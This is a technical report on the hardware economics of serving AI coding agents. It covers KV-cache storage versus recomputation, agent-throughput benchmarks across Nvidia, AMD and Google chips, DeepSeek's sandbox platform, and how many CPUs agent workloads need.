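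The other data an operator keeps is mostly smaller. V4.1-Flash has 748 billion parameters, including a large lookup table, and would take about three-quarters of a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A training checkpoint, a saved copy used to restart an interrupted run, takes several terabytes. The 45 trillion tokens of training data would take roughly 180 terabytes at four bytes per token, and more with the original images. At the same rate, the log of a 200,000-token session takes 0.8 megabytes, less than 1/200 the size of the session's cache. A year of logs for all the sessions in the example would take 2.9 petabytes, about half as much as three days of cache. Users' files and sandbox disk images would add to this. The operator can delete a cache at any time and recompute it from the log, but it can't recompute lost logs or user files.

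### When recomputing is better

Loading a cache saves time only if it is faster than prefill. Ibrahim calculates the minimum speed as follows:

*break-even bandwidth = cache bytes per token × tokens prefilled per second*

In his tests, eight B300s running GLM-5.3 prefilled 52,200 tokens per second, so a saved cache had to load at more than 2.5 gigabytes per second to be faster than recomputing it. The remote store, which used another machine's memory, delivered at most 1.7. Loading the cache for a 16,000-token prompt took 0.88 seconds, while recomputing it took 0.31. Under a steady stream of such requests, some users waited more than 80 seconds while the accelerators were only 7 per cent busy.

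Ibrahim then divided the store among eight server programs, which raised the bandwidth to 10.8 gigabytes per second, and let the accelerators work on other requests during loading. The longest waits fell to under a second. Each load still had a fixed delay of about a third of a second, so prompts shorter than about 17,000 tokens were faster to recompute than to load. Loading them can be worthwhile on a busy system anyway, because it leaves the accelerators free for other requests.

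*Building py-kvcache* also found that short prefixes are not worth loading. For Llama 3.2 3B with an SSD, the saved prefix had to be at least about 6,200 tokens long, which is 77.8 per cent of an 8,000-token prompt but only 7.8 per cent of an 80,000-token one. DeepSeek's compression greatly reduces the bandwidth needed to make loading worthwhile. At 890 bytes per token and GLM-5.3's prefill speed, the break-even bandwidth would be only 46 megabytes per second. V4.1-Flash probably prefills faster than GLM-5.3, which would raise the break-even point, but a single modern SSD can read several gigabytes per second.

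The cheaper option in money also depends on how long the cache waits. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) sets out a cost model for texts that many users share. In a conversation, the operator has to pay for the first prefill in any case, so the model reduces to a simple condition. Storing is cheaper if:

*number of reuses × (cost of prefill − cost of loading) > cost of storage*

Ray and colleagues used cloud prices to compare the cost of storing a cache with the cost of recomputing it. With Amazon's B200 accelerators and S3 storage, storing a V4-Pro cache for a day was far cheaper than recomputing it, but storing it for a month was slightly more expensive. Their figures imply a break-even point of about 26 days. For V4-Flash it is about 10 days, because each megabyte of its cache takes less computing to produce. On Microsoft's Azure, storing was still cheaper after a month, while at GMI, a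 smaller provider, recomputing was already cheaper after a day.

These break-even points are probably too early, because they assume that accelerators run at their peak speed. Ray and colleagues also estimate that recomputing 100,000 tokens on V4-Pro takes about 15 seconds in practice and costs $0.47. Storing the resulting gigabyte on S3 costs about two cents a month, so $0.47 would pay for more than a year and a half of storage. But the comparison assumes that the user comes back. An operator has to store every cache but saves a prefill only when someone returns. If only one cache in ten were reused, a break-even point of 26 days would fall to less than three. A limit of a few days, like DeepSeek's, makes sense if most users who return do so quickly.

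DeepSeek's prices reflect the difference between cached and uncached input. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that a million input tokens for V4.1-Flash cost $0.003 if cached and $0.15 if not, a ratio of 50. For V4-Flash, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed $0.007 and $0.22, a ratio of about 31. Prices for both models double at peak hours.

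At the new off-peak prices, the input for an average session in Wu and colleagues' data would cost about 2.5 cents, down from about 5 cents on V4-Flash. Without a cache, it would cost 77 cents. Cached tokens would still account for 60 per cent of the 2.5 cents, because there are so many of them. DeepSeek (2026) likewise said, when it announced V4.1-Flash, that charges for cached input often make up a large share of the cost of agents.

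### Storage's share of spending

Storage accounts for little of what companies spend on AI hardware. The market research firm IDC reports in *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) that servers made up $87.6 billion, or 97.6 per cent, of spending in the first quarter of 2026, and storage only $2.2 billion, or 2.4 per cent. Storage's true share is probably somewhat higher, because IDC's term "external storage" suggests that it counts the drives inside servers as part of the servers. Host memory, where V4.1-Flash keeps its window entries, would also count as server spending.

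Judging by the illustrative store, a small share is plausible even for an operator that saves every conversation. At S3's price of about two cents per gigabyte, 5.3 petabytes would cost a little over $100,000 a month. DeepSeek would charge about $9 million a month to prefill the same sessions once at off-peak prices. Storage would cost a little over 1 per cent of that, or about 7 per cent with V4-Flash's larger caches and higher prices. Fast SSDs cost several times as much as S3, but storage would still be much cheaper than the accelerators whose work it reduces.

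IDC also reports that businesses are now making storage purchases they can no longer put off, after spending one or two years buying accelerators and servers instead of replacing old storage. Much of this spending replaces ordinary business storage, so it is weak evidence that saved conversations are becoming a major expense. IDC expects total spending on AI infrastructure to rise by about 56 per cent in 2026, to $497 billion, so storage spending would have to grow even faster to raise its share above 2.4 per cent.

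The supply of memory and storage may matter more than their total cost. IDC lists shortages of these components among the main constraints on growth in AI infrastructure, because they raise server prices and slow purchases. The delayed storage purchases add to demand for the same parts. A smaller cache helps with both shortages. The same high-bandwidth memory can hold global entries for about four times as many conversations with V4.1-Flash as with V4-Flash, and the same disks can hold about eight times as many.

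Anyone can download V4.1-Flash, but the software and hardware for storing its caches are a separate investment. In its announcement, DeepSeek invites operators planning deployments with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch. A smaller operator can save caches on the SSDs in its own servers, but must then either send each returning user to a machine that holds the right cache or prefill the conversation again.

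## Measuring hardware by how many agents it can serve

Nvidia's GB300 accelerator is about two and a half times as fast as the older H200 in peak 8-bit arithmetic. But it serves about forty times as many coding agents per chip (57.5 versus 1.4), according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The scores come from a benchmark launched in June 2026 and described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). Quilici and colleagues released another benchmark, AgentX, in August. Both replay recorded agent sessions on real machines, because peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast a machine can write text.

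### Why memory speed limits decode

To write a token, an accelerator has to read the model's active parameters from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token. Kimi K2.6, like most large open-weight models, is a mixture of experts: it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and so uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. However fast the arithmetic, the chip cannot finish before the data arrives:

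*time per token ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth*

Suppose a model has 16 billion active parameters of one byte each, and the chip reads 8 terabytes per second, as the GB200 and GB300 do. Reading them for each token takes at least 2 milliseconds, so a single stream of text cannot exceed 500 tokens per second. Each parameter also requires one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 32 billion operations per token, which a chip with a peak of 5 quadrillion operations per second could finish in 6.4 microseconds. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and doubling their speed would not raise the limit.

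Prefill differs from decode because the model can process many input tokens in one pass. For 8,000 tokens, reading the same weights still takes 2 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 51. Epoch AI finds that, for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s, arithmetic limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode.

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token each time the hardware reads the model's weights. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple decode output but raises total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

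Real machines fall well short of these limits. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their memory bandwidth, and each pass had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for things like communication between chips. That delay alone would limit a single stream to 200 passes per second, so a chip's links to other chips can matter as much as its memory.

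### Why speed costs more

The conversations in a batch share one reading of the weights, but the machine also has to read each conversation's own KV cache:

*time per pass ≥ (weights + conversations × cache per conversation) ÷ memory bandwidth*

With Kimi K2.6, reading the caches would take as long as reading the weights at about 1,800 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. At 128,000 tokens, each cache takes up 4.5 gigabytes, and the two times would be equal at about 110 conversations. Beyond that point, adding conversations mostly slows down the existing ones. Long contexts also fill the memory sooner. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes, enough for about 46,000 of the short caches or 2,900 of the long ones. A compact cache like DeepSeek's raises both limits.

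A user who wants faster text needs shorter passes, so the operator has to put fewer conversations in each batch or spread the model over more chips. Either way, fewer users share the cost of each chip. SemiAnalysis publishes AgentX results for GB300s running GLM-5.3 at three speeds:

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for each chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 15,727 | $0.04 |
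| 213 | 10,166 | $0.06 |
| 274 | 3,637 | $0.18 |

Making the text 80 per cent faster multiplies the cost by four and a half. The costs are low because the middle column almost certainly includes input tokens, most of them from the cache. If it counted only output, each chip would be generating text for about 100 sessions at once at the slowest speed. At GLM-5.3's 48,400 bytes per token and AgentX's median input of 142,000 tokens, the caches for those sessions would take up about 700 gigabytes, but a GB300 has only 288 gigabytes of memory.

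A third benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, shows a wider range. The industry group MLCommons published it in November 2026, and Nvidia (2026) says its new Vera Rubin rack leads on agent work. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for that system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second in total, or 31.9 for each user. With five requests, it generated 804 in total, or 160.9 for each user. Each user got text five times as fast, but the system produced about a sixtieth as much. It might be able to handle more than five requests at that speed, so the loss in total output is probably smaller than this comparison suggests.

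### Agents per megawatt

For AA-AgentPerf, Artificial Analysis recorded agents using leading open-weight models to fix problems in public code repositories. The sessions run for up to 200 turns. Requests range from about 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. The firm keeps the test sessions private so that vendors cannot tune their machines to them. Vendors may use the same methods as production operators, such as saved caches and speculative decoding, but the firm checks that these do not make the output worse.

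A machine's score is the number of agents it can serve at once without missing two targets. Three-quarters of requests must reach a minimum output speed, and 95 per cent must receive their first token within a time limit. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model in the first tests, there are three tiers based on the speeds of existing commercial services:

| Tier | Minimum tokens per second | Longest wait for the first token |
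|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 | 3 seconds |

The test doubles the number of agents until the machine misses a target, then searches between the last two values for the exact maximum. Artificial Analysis divides that maximum by the power the accelerators draw under load, because electricity supply limits many data centres.

The first results covered Nvidia's H200, B300 and GB300 and AMD's MI355X. Mujtaba reports that the GB300 serves 61,400 agents per megawatt, about 24 times as many as the H200's 2,600. The difference per chip is larger, about fortyfold, but each GB300 also uses more electricity, about 940 watts against 540 for the H200, judging by the scores. Nvidia reports a ratio of up to 20 at the fastest tier, so Mujtaba's figures are probably for a slower tier.

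Part of the gap comes from software tuning. Nvidia submitted the settings for the GB300 and B300, while Artificial Analysis prepared those for the H200 and MI355X. It warns that the latter two may have more room to improve. The power figure covers only the accelerators and their memory. If CPUs, networks and cooling used half of a site's electricity, a megawatt of site power would support about 31,000 agents on GB300s instead of 61,400. The benchmark does not yet run the agents' tools, though Artificial Analysis plans to add a test of CPUs.

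### AgentX and its mixed results

AgentX replays the Claude Code sessions that SemiAnalysis collected. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the firm replaced the users' text and code with synthetic tokens but kept the length of each request, the parts it shared with earlier requests and the pauses while tools ran. In 44 per cent of sessions, the main agent launches subagents, which work in parallel and start with a fresh context. A simulated agent sends its next request only after the earlier ones it depends on have finished, so a faster machine gets through more of a session during the measured hour.

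SemiAnalysis runs each machine with different numbers of agents and plots its output against the speed each user gets. It sets no pass mark, so buyers can compare machines at the speed they need. Quilici and colleagues write that most production services deliver 90 per cent of first tokens within 5 seconds. They consider a wait of more than 5 to 10 seconds borderline for online users.

The ranking of systems changes with the model they serve. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia's racks of 72 GB200s or GB300s were the company's most competitive systems. AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 for performance per dollar on one measure until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM, a widely used serving program, put the B200 ahead. On MiniMax M3, servers with B200s or B300s delivered more performance per dollar than the racks. The software that assigned requests to machines could not always keep up on the racks,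 and nobody had yet tuned M3 to run across so many chips. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia's chips did more than 20 times as well as AMD's at 90 tokens per second per user, although both used the same serving program. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much high-bandwidth memory as the B200, so a gap that large must come mainly from software.

Nvidia reports larger gains in a post on AgentX, with GB300s producing up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as H200s on V4-Pro and up to 80 times as many on Kimi K3. In preliminary results that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed, Nvidia also reports that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times the output of GB300s per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. These ratios depend heavily on the chosen speed. Output falls sharply as a machine approaches its top speed, as in the GLM-5.3 results, so a newer machine can look many times better at a speed the older one can barely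 reach. For Kimi K3, Quilici and colleagues note that developers had not put much work into tuning the model for the H200's generation of chips.

### Separate machines and larger racks

An operator can run prefill and decode on the same accelerators by cutting new input into chunks and processing some of it during each decode pass. This keeps the arithmetic units working while the memory is busy, but a long new prompt can still delay everyone else's output. In one AgentX test described by Quilici and colleagues, making the software decode between chunks of prefill raised output by 141 per cent and cut the longest gaps between tokens by 97 per cent, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Both waits are far above AA-AgentPerf's 10-second limit, so the extra output would not have counted on that benchmark.

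Giving prefill and decode separate machines avoids this conflict. The operator can then choose the number of machines and the batch size for each phase, but has to send every new cache across the network. Nvidia's racks got their best V4-Pro results this way. AMD's version gained only slightly at high loads and did worse than a single server when users wanted fast replies. Transfers can also be very slow if the software splits each cache into thousands of small pieces. In a test with MiniMax M3 where this happened, the slowest 1 per cent of transfers took at least 26.7 seconds. Grouping the pieces reduced that to 0.125 seconds.

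Larger racks address the memory limits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which leaves almost no room for caches or anything else, and Quilici and colleagues report that the model does not fit. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes. Each chip can hold a few of the model's experts and apply them to tokens from every user, so the chips read all the weights in parallel and each read serves a much larger batch. This requires fast links, because tokens have to move between chips in every layer. The MiniMax M3 results show that a rack is poor value for a model that runs well on one server.

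### Chips designed for inference

Google has sold its TPUs to outside customers since 2025. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) published the first AgentX results for the TPUv7. Running GLM-5.2 with eight-bit numbers, the TPUv7 produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and MI355X. Nvidia's chips were cheaper when they used four-bit numbers, with some loss of quality. On Kimi K3, the TPUv7 was competitive with racks of GB300s and beat the other Nvidia and AMD systems by a factor of 1.15 to 2.5. These costs are for Google's customers, and Google presumably pays less. For its eighth generation, Google split the line into the TPUv8t for training and the TPUv8i for inference. SemiAnalysis's benchmark suite also includes OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño.

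Groq and Cerebras replaced high-bandwidth memory with SRAM, which is on the processor itself. SRAM is many times faster, which raises the limit on decode speed, but it takes up far more space per byte. An operator therefore needs many chips to hold a large model, and long KV caches use up scarce memory that the weights also need. The design suits users who will pay for very fast text more than operators who want the most agents per dollar.

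Nvidia licensed Groq's technology non-exclusively in December 2025, and Groq's founder and other employees moved to Nvidia. Nvidia now lists a resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX, as the part of its Vera Rubin platform for the fastest responses, alongside Rubin accelerators for prefill and ordinary decode. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a contract with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of capacity, to arrive in stages through 2028. That is about 40 per cent of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, but around an eighth of what forecasters expect it to have at the end of 2026. AA-AgentPerf is open to SRAM machines, but its first results included only Nvidia and AMD accelerators with conventional memory.

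### Is capacity keeping up with demand?

Arithmetic is a poor measure of the world's supply of AI chips, just as it is of a single chip. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and expresses capacity in GB300 equivalents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The average chip could therefore serve about 77 per cent more agent work per unit of arithmetic than a year earlier.

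In a May 2026 article for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. Epoch AI describes the article as their opinion. They calculated that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if all of them ran Kimi K2.6 on requests with 8,000 input tokens. The rate fell to 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens and 500 million with 128,000. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

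Demand was harder to estimate. Google was processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, and by one estimate so were all providers combined. Emberson and Sevilla also considered what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Overall, they estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

The newer figure for supply does not reverse the conclusion, because 4.6-fold growth in supply is still less than half the tenfold growth in demand, but it does give operators more time. If demand started at 4 billion tokens per second, it would overtake the supply for 8,000-token requests after about 18 months at the old growth rate and 25 months at the new one. For 25,000-token requests, the time would increase from under five months to about six. For the longest requests, demand would already be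 eight times supply at the start.

The May estimate is weakest for those long requests because it assumes that the model reads all 128,000 tokens from the start every time, but coding agents take nearly all of their input from the cache. Without most of that prefill, the same chips could serve several times as many agents. If caching tripled the supply, demand would catch up about 17 months later at the new growth rate. On the demand side, many of the tokens in the tenfold figure come from models that are smaller than Kimi K2.6 and need less hardware.

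According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in October 2026, though they are far from typical users. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) ask instead whether there will be enough work for agents. They calculate from forecasts of high-bandwidth memory that chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. AA-AgentPerf's scores suggest that this is plausible. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could serve about 86 million agents on V4-Pro if operators used every chip only for this.

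A shortage is therefore more likely for the largest models, long contexts and fast responses than for AI in general. Emberson and Sevilla expect a shortage to raise the price of the best models while most users move to smaller ones. Li and Bye identify the supply of high-bandwidth memory as the limit on how many accelerators producers can make, so producers cannot respond quickly.

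## DeepSeek's sandboxes and the ordinary processors agents need

AA-AgentPerf and AgentX replay recorded sessions, so the agents' commands never run. A real agent needs a sandbox to run them in. For a coding agent, the sandbox usually holds a copy of a code repository, the software the code depends on, and often a set of tests for checking whether the agent has succeeded. The sandbox must also keep the agent's changes, so that a package installed in step 3 is still there in step 40. The operator therefore needs a separate sandbox for each task in progress.

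Reinforcement learning needs sandboxes in bursts, because the model attempts tasks in large batches and each attempt needs a sandbox before it can start. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform DeepSeek built for this purpose, on which a single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes. DeepSeek also uses the platform to evaluate models and to prepare new training tasks. To prepare a task, an agent sets up a repository in a sandbox, and the platform saves the sandbox's disk for later runs.

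DeepSeek divides the platform into "scale units", each with about 160 servers, 30,000 CPU cores (the parts of a CPU that each run a program independently) and 250 terabytes of memory. On a typical day, one unit runs about three million sandboxes, with a peak of around 380,000 at once, and it can create more than 5,000 per second. The median container lasts 17 minutes. If the average were the same, about 36,000 sandboxes would be running at any moment. A few last more than three hours, which raises the average, but even an average of one hour would give only 125,000, so bursts determine how much hardware the unit needs.

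When DeepSeek's own servers are more than 80 per cent busy, the platform sends some new sandboxes to machines rented from a cloud provider. For one scale unit, 200 cloud machines handle about 30 per cent of the overflow.

### Four kinds of environment

DSec offers four kinds of environment, which differ mainly in how much of an operating system each has to itself. The kernel, the central part of an operating system, controls access to memory, disks and other hardware.

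| Kind | How it works | Typical use | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | Runs one short job in a container that already exists and keeps nothing afterwards | Contest problems, compiling code, timing GPU programs | Lowest |
| Container | Has its own files and programs but shares a kernel with other containers | Software engineering, general tool use | Low |
| MicroVM | A small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel | Security tasks, using a computer | Higher |
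| Full virtual machine | A complete simulated computer that can run other operating systems | Android, graphical programs | Highest |

Containers and microVMs account for most of DeepSeek's sandboxes and most of the hardware. Researchers use all four kinds of sandbox through one software library but have to choose the right kind for each task. Agents may misuse their environments, so they need to be isolated, which adds cost. A DeepSeek server has run at least 3,200 containers without trouble, compared with 800 microVMs, so giving every sandbox its own kernel, as microVMs do, can take about four times as many servers.

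### Loading disk images

A sandbox starts from a disk image, which contains all the files it needs. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports images of 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes for a set of coding tasks. DeepSeek's sandboxes used more than 130 terabytes of image data in one week, including over 150,000 task-specific workspaces. No single server can hold that much, and keeping popular images on each server would help little, because within one job the median container image served only three sandboxes and the median microVM image only one.

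But a sandbox reads very little of its image, between 4 and 13 per cent of the data in Huang and colleagues' samples. DSec therefore keeps the images on a shared file system and fetches each piece when a program reads it. The shared system is fast for large reads but slow for small ones, so each server keeps a local index of a container's files. Anything the agent writes also goes to the local disk.

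Huang and colleagues tested loading container images on demand by starting 8,192 containers on ten servers. The job took about 35 minutes, the same as when the images were already on the servers. When the servers downloaded complete images first, the job took more than an hour and wrote about 1,600 gigabytes to each server's disk, compared with 700 for loading on demand.

DSec also builds each environment from separate layers for the operating system, the task's repository and the agent's tools. When a tool changes, DeepSeek rebuilds only that tool's layer, instead of every image that would otherwise contain it. Jobs also start faster because the server can attach the layers without unpacking them. In another test, a workload took 45 minutes with layers and 79 minutes when every sandbox had to unpack a compressed archive.

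### Recovering from interruptions

DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any job on its accelerators to make room for a more urgent one, even if an agent has been working for an hour. The agent's sandbox keeps running because it is on a separate CPU server. In earlier versions, however, the program that controlled the agent ran alongside the training job and stopped with it.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DSec dealt with this by logging every command and its result. After an interruption, the control program repeated its steps, and DSec returned the logged results instead of running the commands again. Some commands are not safe to repeat, such as one that adds a line to a file, because a second run would add the line again.

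For V4.1, DeepSeek moved the control program onto DSec as well, so an interrupted job can reconnect and continue. While the job is suspended, DSec freezes its containers and moves much of their memory to disk. It saves microVMs as snapshots and shuts them down. A suspended job therefore takes up disk space but little memory, and the next request wakes its sandbox.

DeepSeek saves each token as the model produces it, so an interrupted answer can resume from the last saved token. Restarting from the beginning would be simpler, but it would distort the training. Long answers are more likely to be interrupted than short ones, so short answers would be over-represented among those that finished, and the model would learn to write less.

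### Fitting thousands of sandboxes on one server

An agent's sandbox is idle while the model generates text. About 90 per cent of sandboxes on DSec average no more than 5 per cent of their requested CPU capacity. The platform can therefore allocate the same cores to many sandboxes, a practice called overcommitment.

Memory is harder to share than CPU cores because a waiting program uses no CPU time but keeps its data in memory. A sample request in Huang and colleagues' paper is for four cores and four gigabytes of memory. If all 380,000 sandboxes at the peak had been this size, they would have reserved about fifty times the scale unit's cores but only six times its memory.

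Zheng and colleagues found the same imbalance when they ran Claude Code on 144 software tasks. The agent used an average of 8 to 13 per cent of one core, depending on the model. It used about 185 megabytes of memory at rest, but this could jump to between 2 and 4 gigabytes for a second or two during a test run. An operator that reserved the peak amount for every agent could fit only 32 to 64 agents on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, and more than 60 per cent of the machine's CPU capacity would be idle. If the operator reserves less, the operating system may kill an agent that runs out of memory, which destroys the agent's work.

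At its peak, DeepSeek's scale unit has about 660 megabytes of memory per sandbox, which is enough only because few sandboxes reach their maximum at the same moment. DeepSeek also reduces the memory each sandbox needs. In a test, letting microVMs on the same server share one copy of their image data cut peak memory use by 40 per cent. Other software reclaims memory that a microVM has stopped using.

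Crowding can also slow agents that have to act within a time limit. When other work took up half of a server's capacity, each move by a chess-playing agent took 45 per cent longer. DSec reduced the slowdown to 17 per cent by giving the agent priority and keeping lower-priority work off the physical core the agent was using.

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each server can now run more than 2,500 live containers without measurable slowdown, up from about 1,000. DeepSeek did this by dividing the server into several virtual machines, each tied to one group of cores and the memory closest to them. Containers in different groups therefore do not compete for the same kernel, and a memory shortage stays within one group.

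A million sandboxes need 1,000 servers at 1,000 containers per server, or 400 servers at 2,500 containers per server. At its peak, the scale unit ran 380,000 sandboxes on 160 servers, or about 420 servers per million sandboxes, which suggests that 400 is realistic. A million microVMs would take 1,250 servers at the density DeepSeek has observed.

Higher density explains only part of DSec's growth. When DeepSeek released V4, one cluster managed hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at a time, but training V4.1 required millions. At 380,000 sandboxes per scale unit, two million would fill more than five units. To avoid a central bottleneck, several copies of the scheduling program independently assign sandboxes to servers. These copies sometimes use outdated information, so each server can reject a sandbox it has no room for.

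### How much of an agent's time depends on CPUs?

Besides the coding agent, Raj and colleagues timed four other kinds of agent on the same two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 accelerator, and the other had a 72-core Nvidia CPU and a faster accelerator, the H200. The table shows the share of total time spent on tools.

| Agent's task | Main tool | Slower accelerator | Faster accelerator |
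|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Document search | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Molecular modelling | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarising pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Running programs | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Mathematics | Online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

The web figures leave out the time spent fetching pages, which varied widely with the network. The paper's headline figure, that tools take up to 88 per cent of total time, applies only to certain tasks. For medium-sized molecules, the share was about half as large. The document search compared each question with every entry in a 115-gigabyte collection, whereas most commercial search systems use a much faster approximate method. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, which raises the tools' share of total time in every test. Two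 of the paper's five authors work at Intel, which sells CPUs.

The measurements under load are better evidence that operators need more CPUs. When the number of simultaneous coding tasks doubled from 64 to 128, the average tool call took 53 per cent longer on the Intel CPU and 94 per cent longer on the Nvidia one, while the model's work took only 18 and 6 per cent longer, respectively. At that point the accelerators can sit idle while the CPUs finish. Better scheduling recovers part of the loss. For the web agent, admitting only 64 tasks at a time increased output 1.7-fold under heavy load.

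Zheng and colleagues' coding agents spent 40 to 45 per cent of their time waiting for the model and only 13 to 24 per cent running tools. Starting the sandbox and the agent took the remaining 31 to 48 per cent, even though the images were already on the machine. Most of that delay came from preparing the images' files. Software can reduce this delay, as DeepSeek's layers do, so it is weak evidence that agents need more powerful CPUs.

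Adding cores also does little for a single coding agent. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs of a 30-billion-parameter model on a desktop CPU with eight fast cores. Giving one agent all eight cores instead of one sped up its CPU work by less than 5 per cent. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz sped up CPU work by 15 per cent for one agent and by 34 per cent for eight agents running at once.

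This makes sense if a coding agent mostly runs one command after another, so that more cores let an operator run more agents but don't make each one faster. Still, when eight agents shared eight cores, the median task took about 20 per cent longer than it did for an agent running alone. Other work can benefit much more from extra cores. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test by Choi and colleagues in which a question-answering agent ran 13 times faster with eight cores than with two.

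### Do agents shift spending towards CPUs?

Several analysts expect agents to increase the number of CPUs per GPU in data centres. In *The Great Rebalance*, the market research firm TrendForce puts the current ratio at one CPU for every four to eight GPUs and expects it to reach between 1:1 and 1:2 where agents are in use. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026) describes a rise from 1:8 towards 1:1 in inference clusters. In *Secret Agent CPU*, an article for the analysis firm Creative Strategies, Bajarin (2026) also expects the ratio to approach 1:1. But in his model of a one-gigawatt site, the best share of power for dedicated CPU racks is only about 5 per cent, and the benefit disappears at about 10 per cent.

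These forecasts are closer than they look, because a CPU uses less power than an accelerator and costs much less. Bajarin puts a rack of CPUs at about $300,000 and a rack of GPUs at more than $4 million, with the GPU rack drawing about seven times as much power. If CPU racks get 5 per cent of a site's power and GPU racks get the rest, the site has one CPU rack for every 2.7 GPU racks. If each CPU rack holds 60 chips, as one of Arm's does, and each GPU rack holds 72, there would be about one CPU for every three GPUs, not counting the CPUs inside the GPU racks. The CPU racks would make up 27 per cent of all racks but less than 3 per cent of their cost.

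Bajarin estimates that this arrangement would raise the site's token output by about 2 per cent and cut the cost per token by about 3.7 per cent. He also gives a 1.7 per cent increase in capital cost, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. A 1.7 per cent *decrease* would fit them, and capital cost should fall when cheap racks replace expensive ones within a fixed power supply.

The model's main assumption is that GPUs sit idle for 12 to 22 per cent of inference time while CPUs work. But a GPU can serve other agents while one waits for a tool call, so it sits idle only if there are too few agents or if the CPUs cannot keep up, as in Raj and colleagues' tests. An operator with many users and enough CPUs would therefore gain less from adding CPUs than Bajarin estimates.

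The density figures allow a rough check on the ratios. In AA-AgentPerf, one GB300 accelerator served 57.5 coding agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a million agents would need about 17,400 accelerators. The table shows how many CPU servers those agents would also need, assuming one sandbox per agent and servers that each have two CPUs, 1.5 terabytes of memory and a power draw of 1.5 kilowatts.

| How the operator packs sandboxes | Sandboxes per server | Servers | CPUs to accelerators | CPU servers' share of power |
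|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers, as at DeepSeek | 2,500 | 400 | 1:22 | 4% |
| MicroVMs, as at DeepSeek | 800 | 1,250 | 1:7 | 10% |
| Four gigabytes reserved for each | 375 | 2,700 | 1:3 | 20% |

The last column overstates the CPUs' share because it counts whole servers for the CPUs but only chips and memory for the accelerators. Even the packing that gives each agent the most cores requires far less than one CPU per accelerator. With 96-core CPUs, like those in DeepSeek's test servers, a 1:1 ratio would give each agent about 1.7 cores, more than ten times what Zheng and colleagues' agents used on average.

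Smaller models would raise the ratio. V4.1-Flash uses about a third as many parameters per output token as V4-Pro, so each accelerator could probably serve more agents, each of which would still need a sandbox. Sessions left open for hours also add to the count, unless the operator suspends their sandboxes. Some systems already have far more CPUs per GPU than the table suggests. Adiletta and colleagues mention SwarmX, a scheduling system that its developers evaluated on infrastructure with nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs. That is about ten 96-core CPUs per GPU, though a cluster of that size may also run many other workloads.

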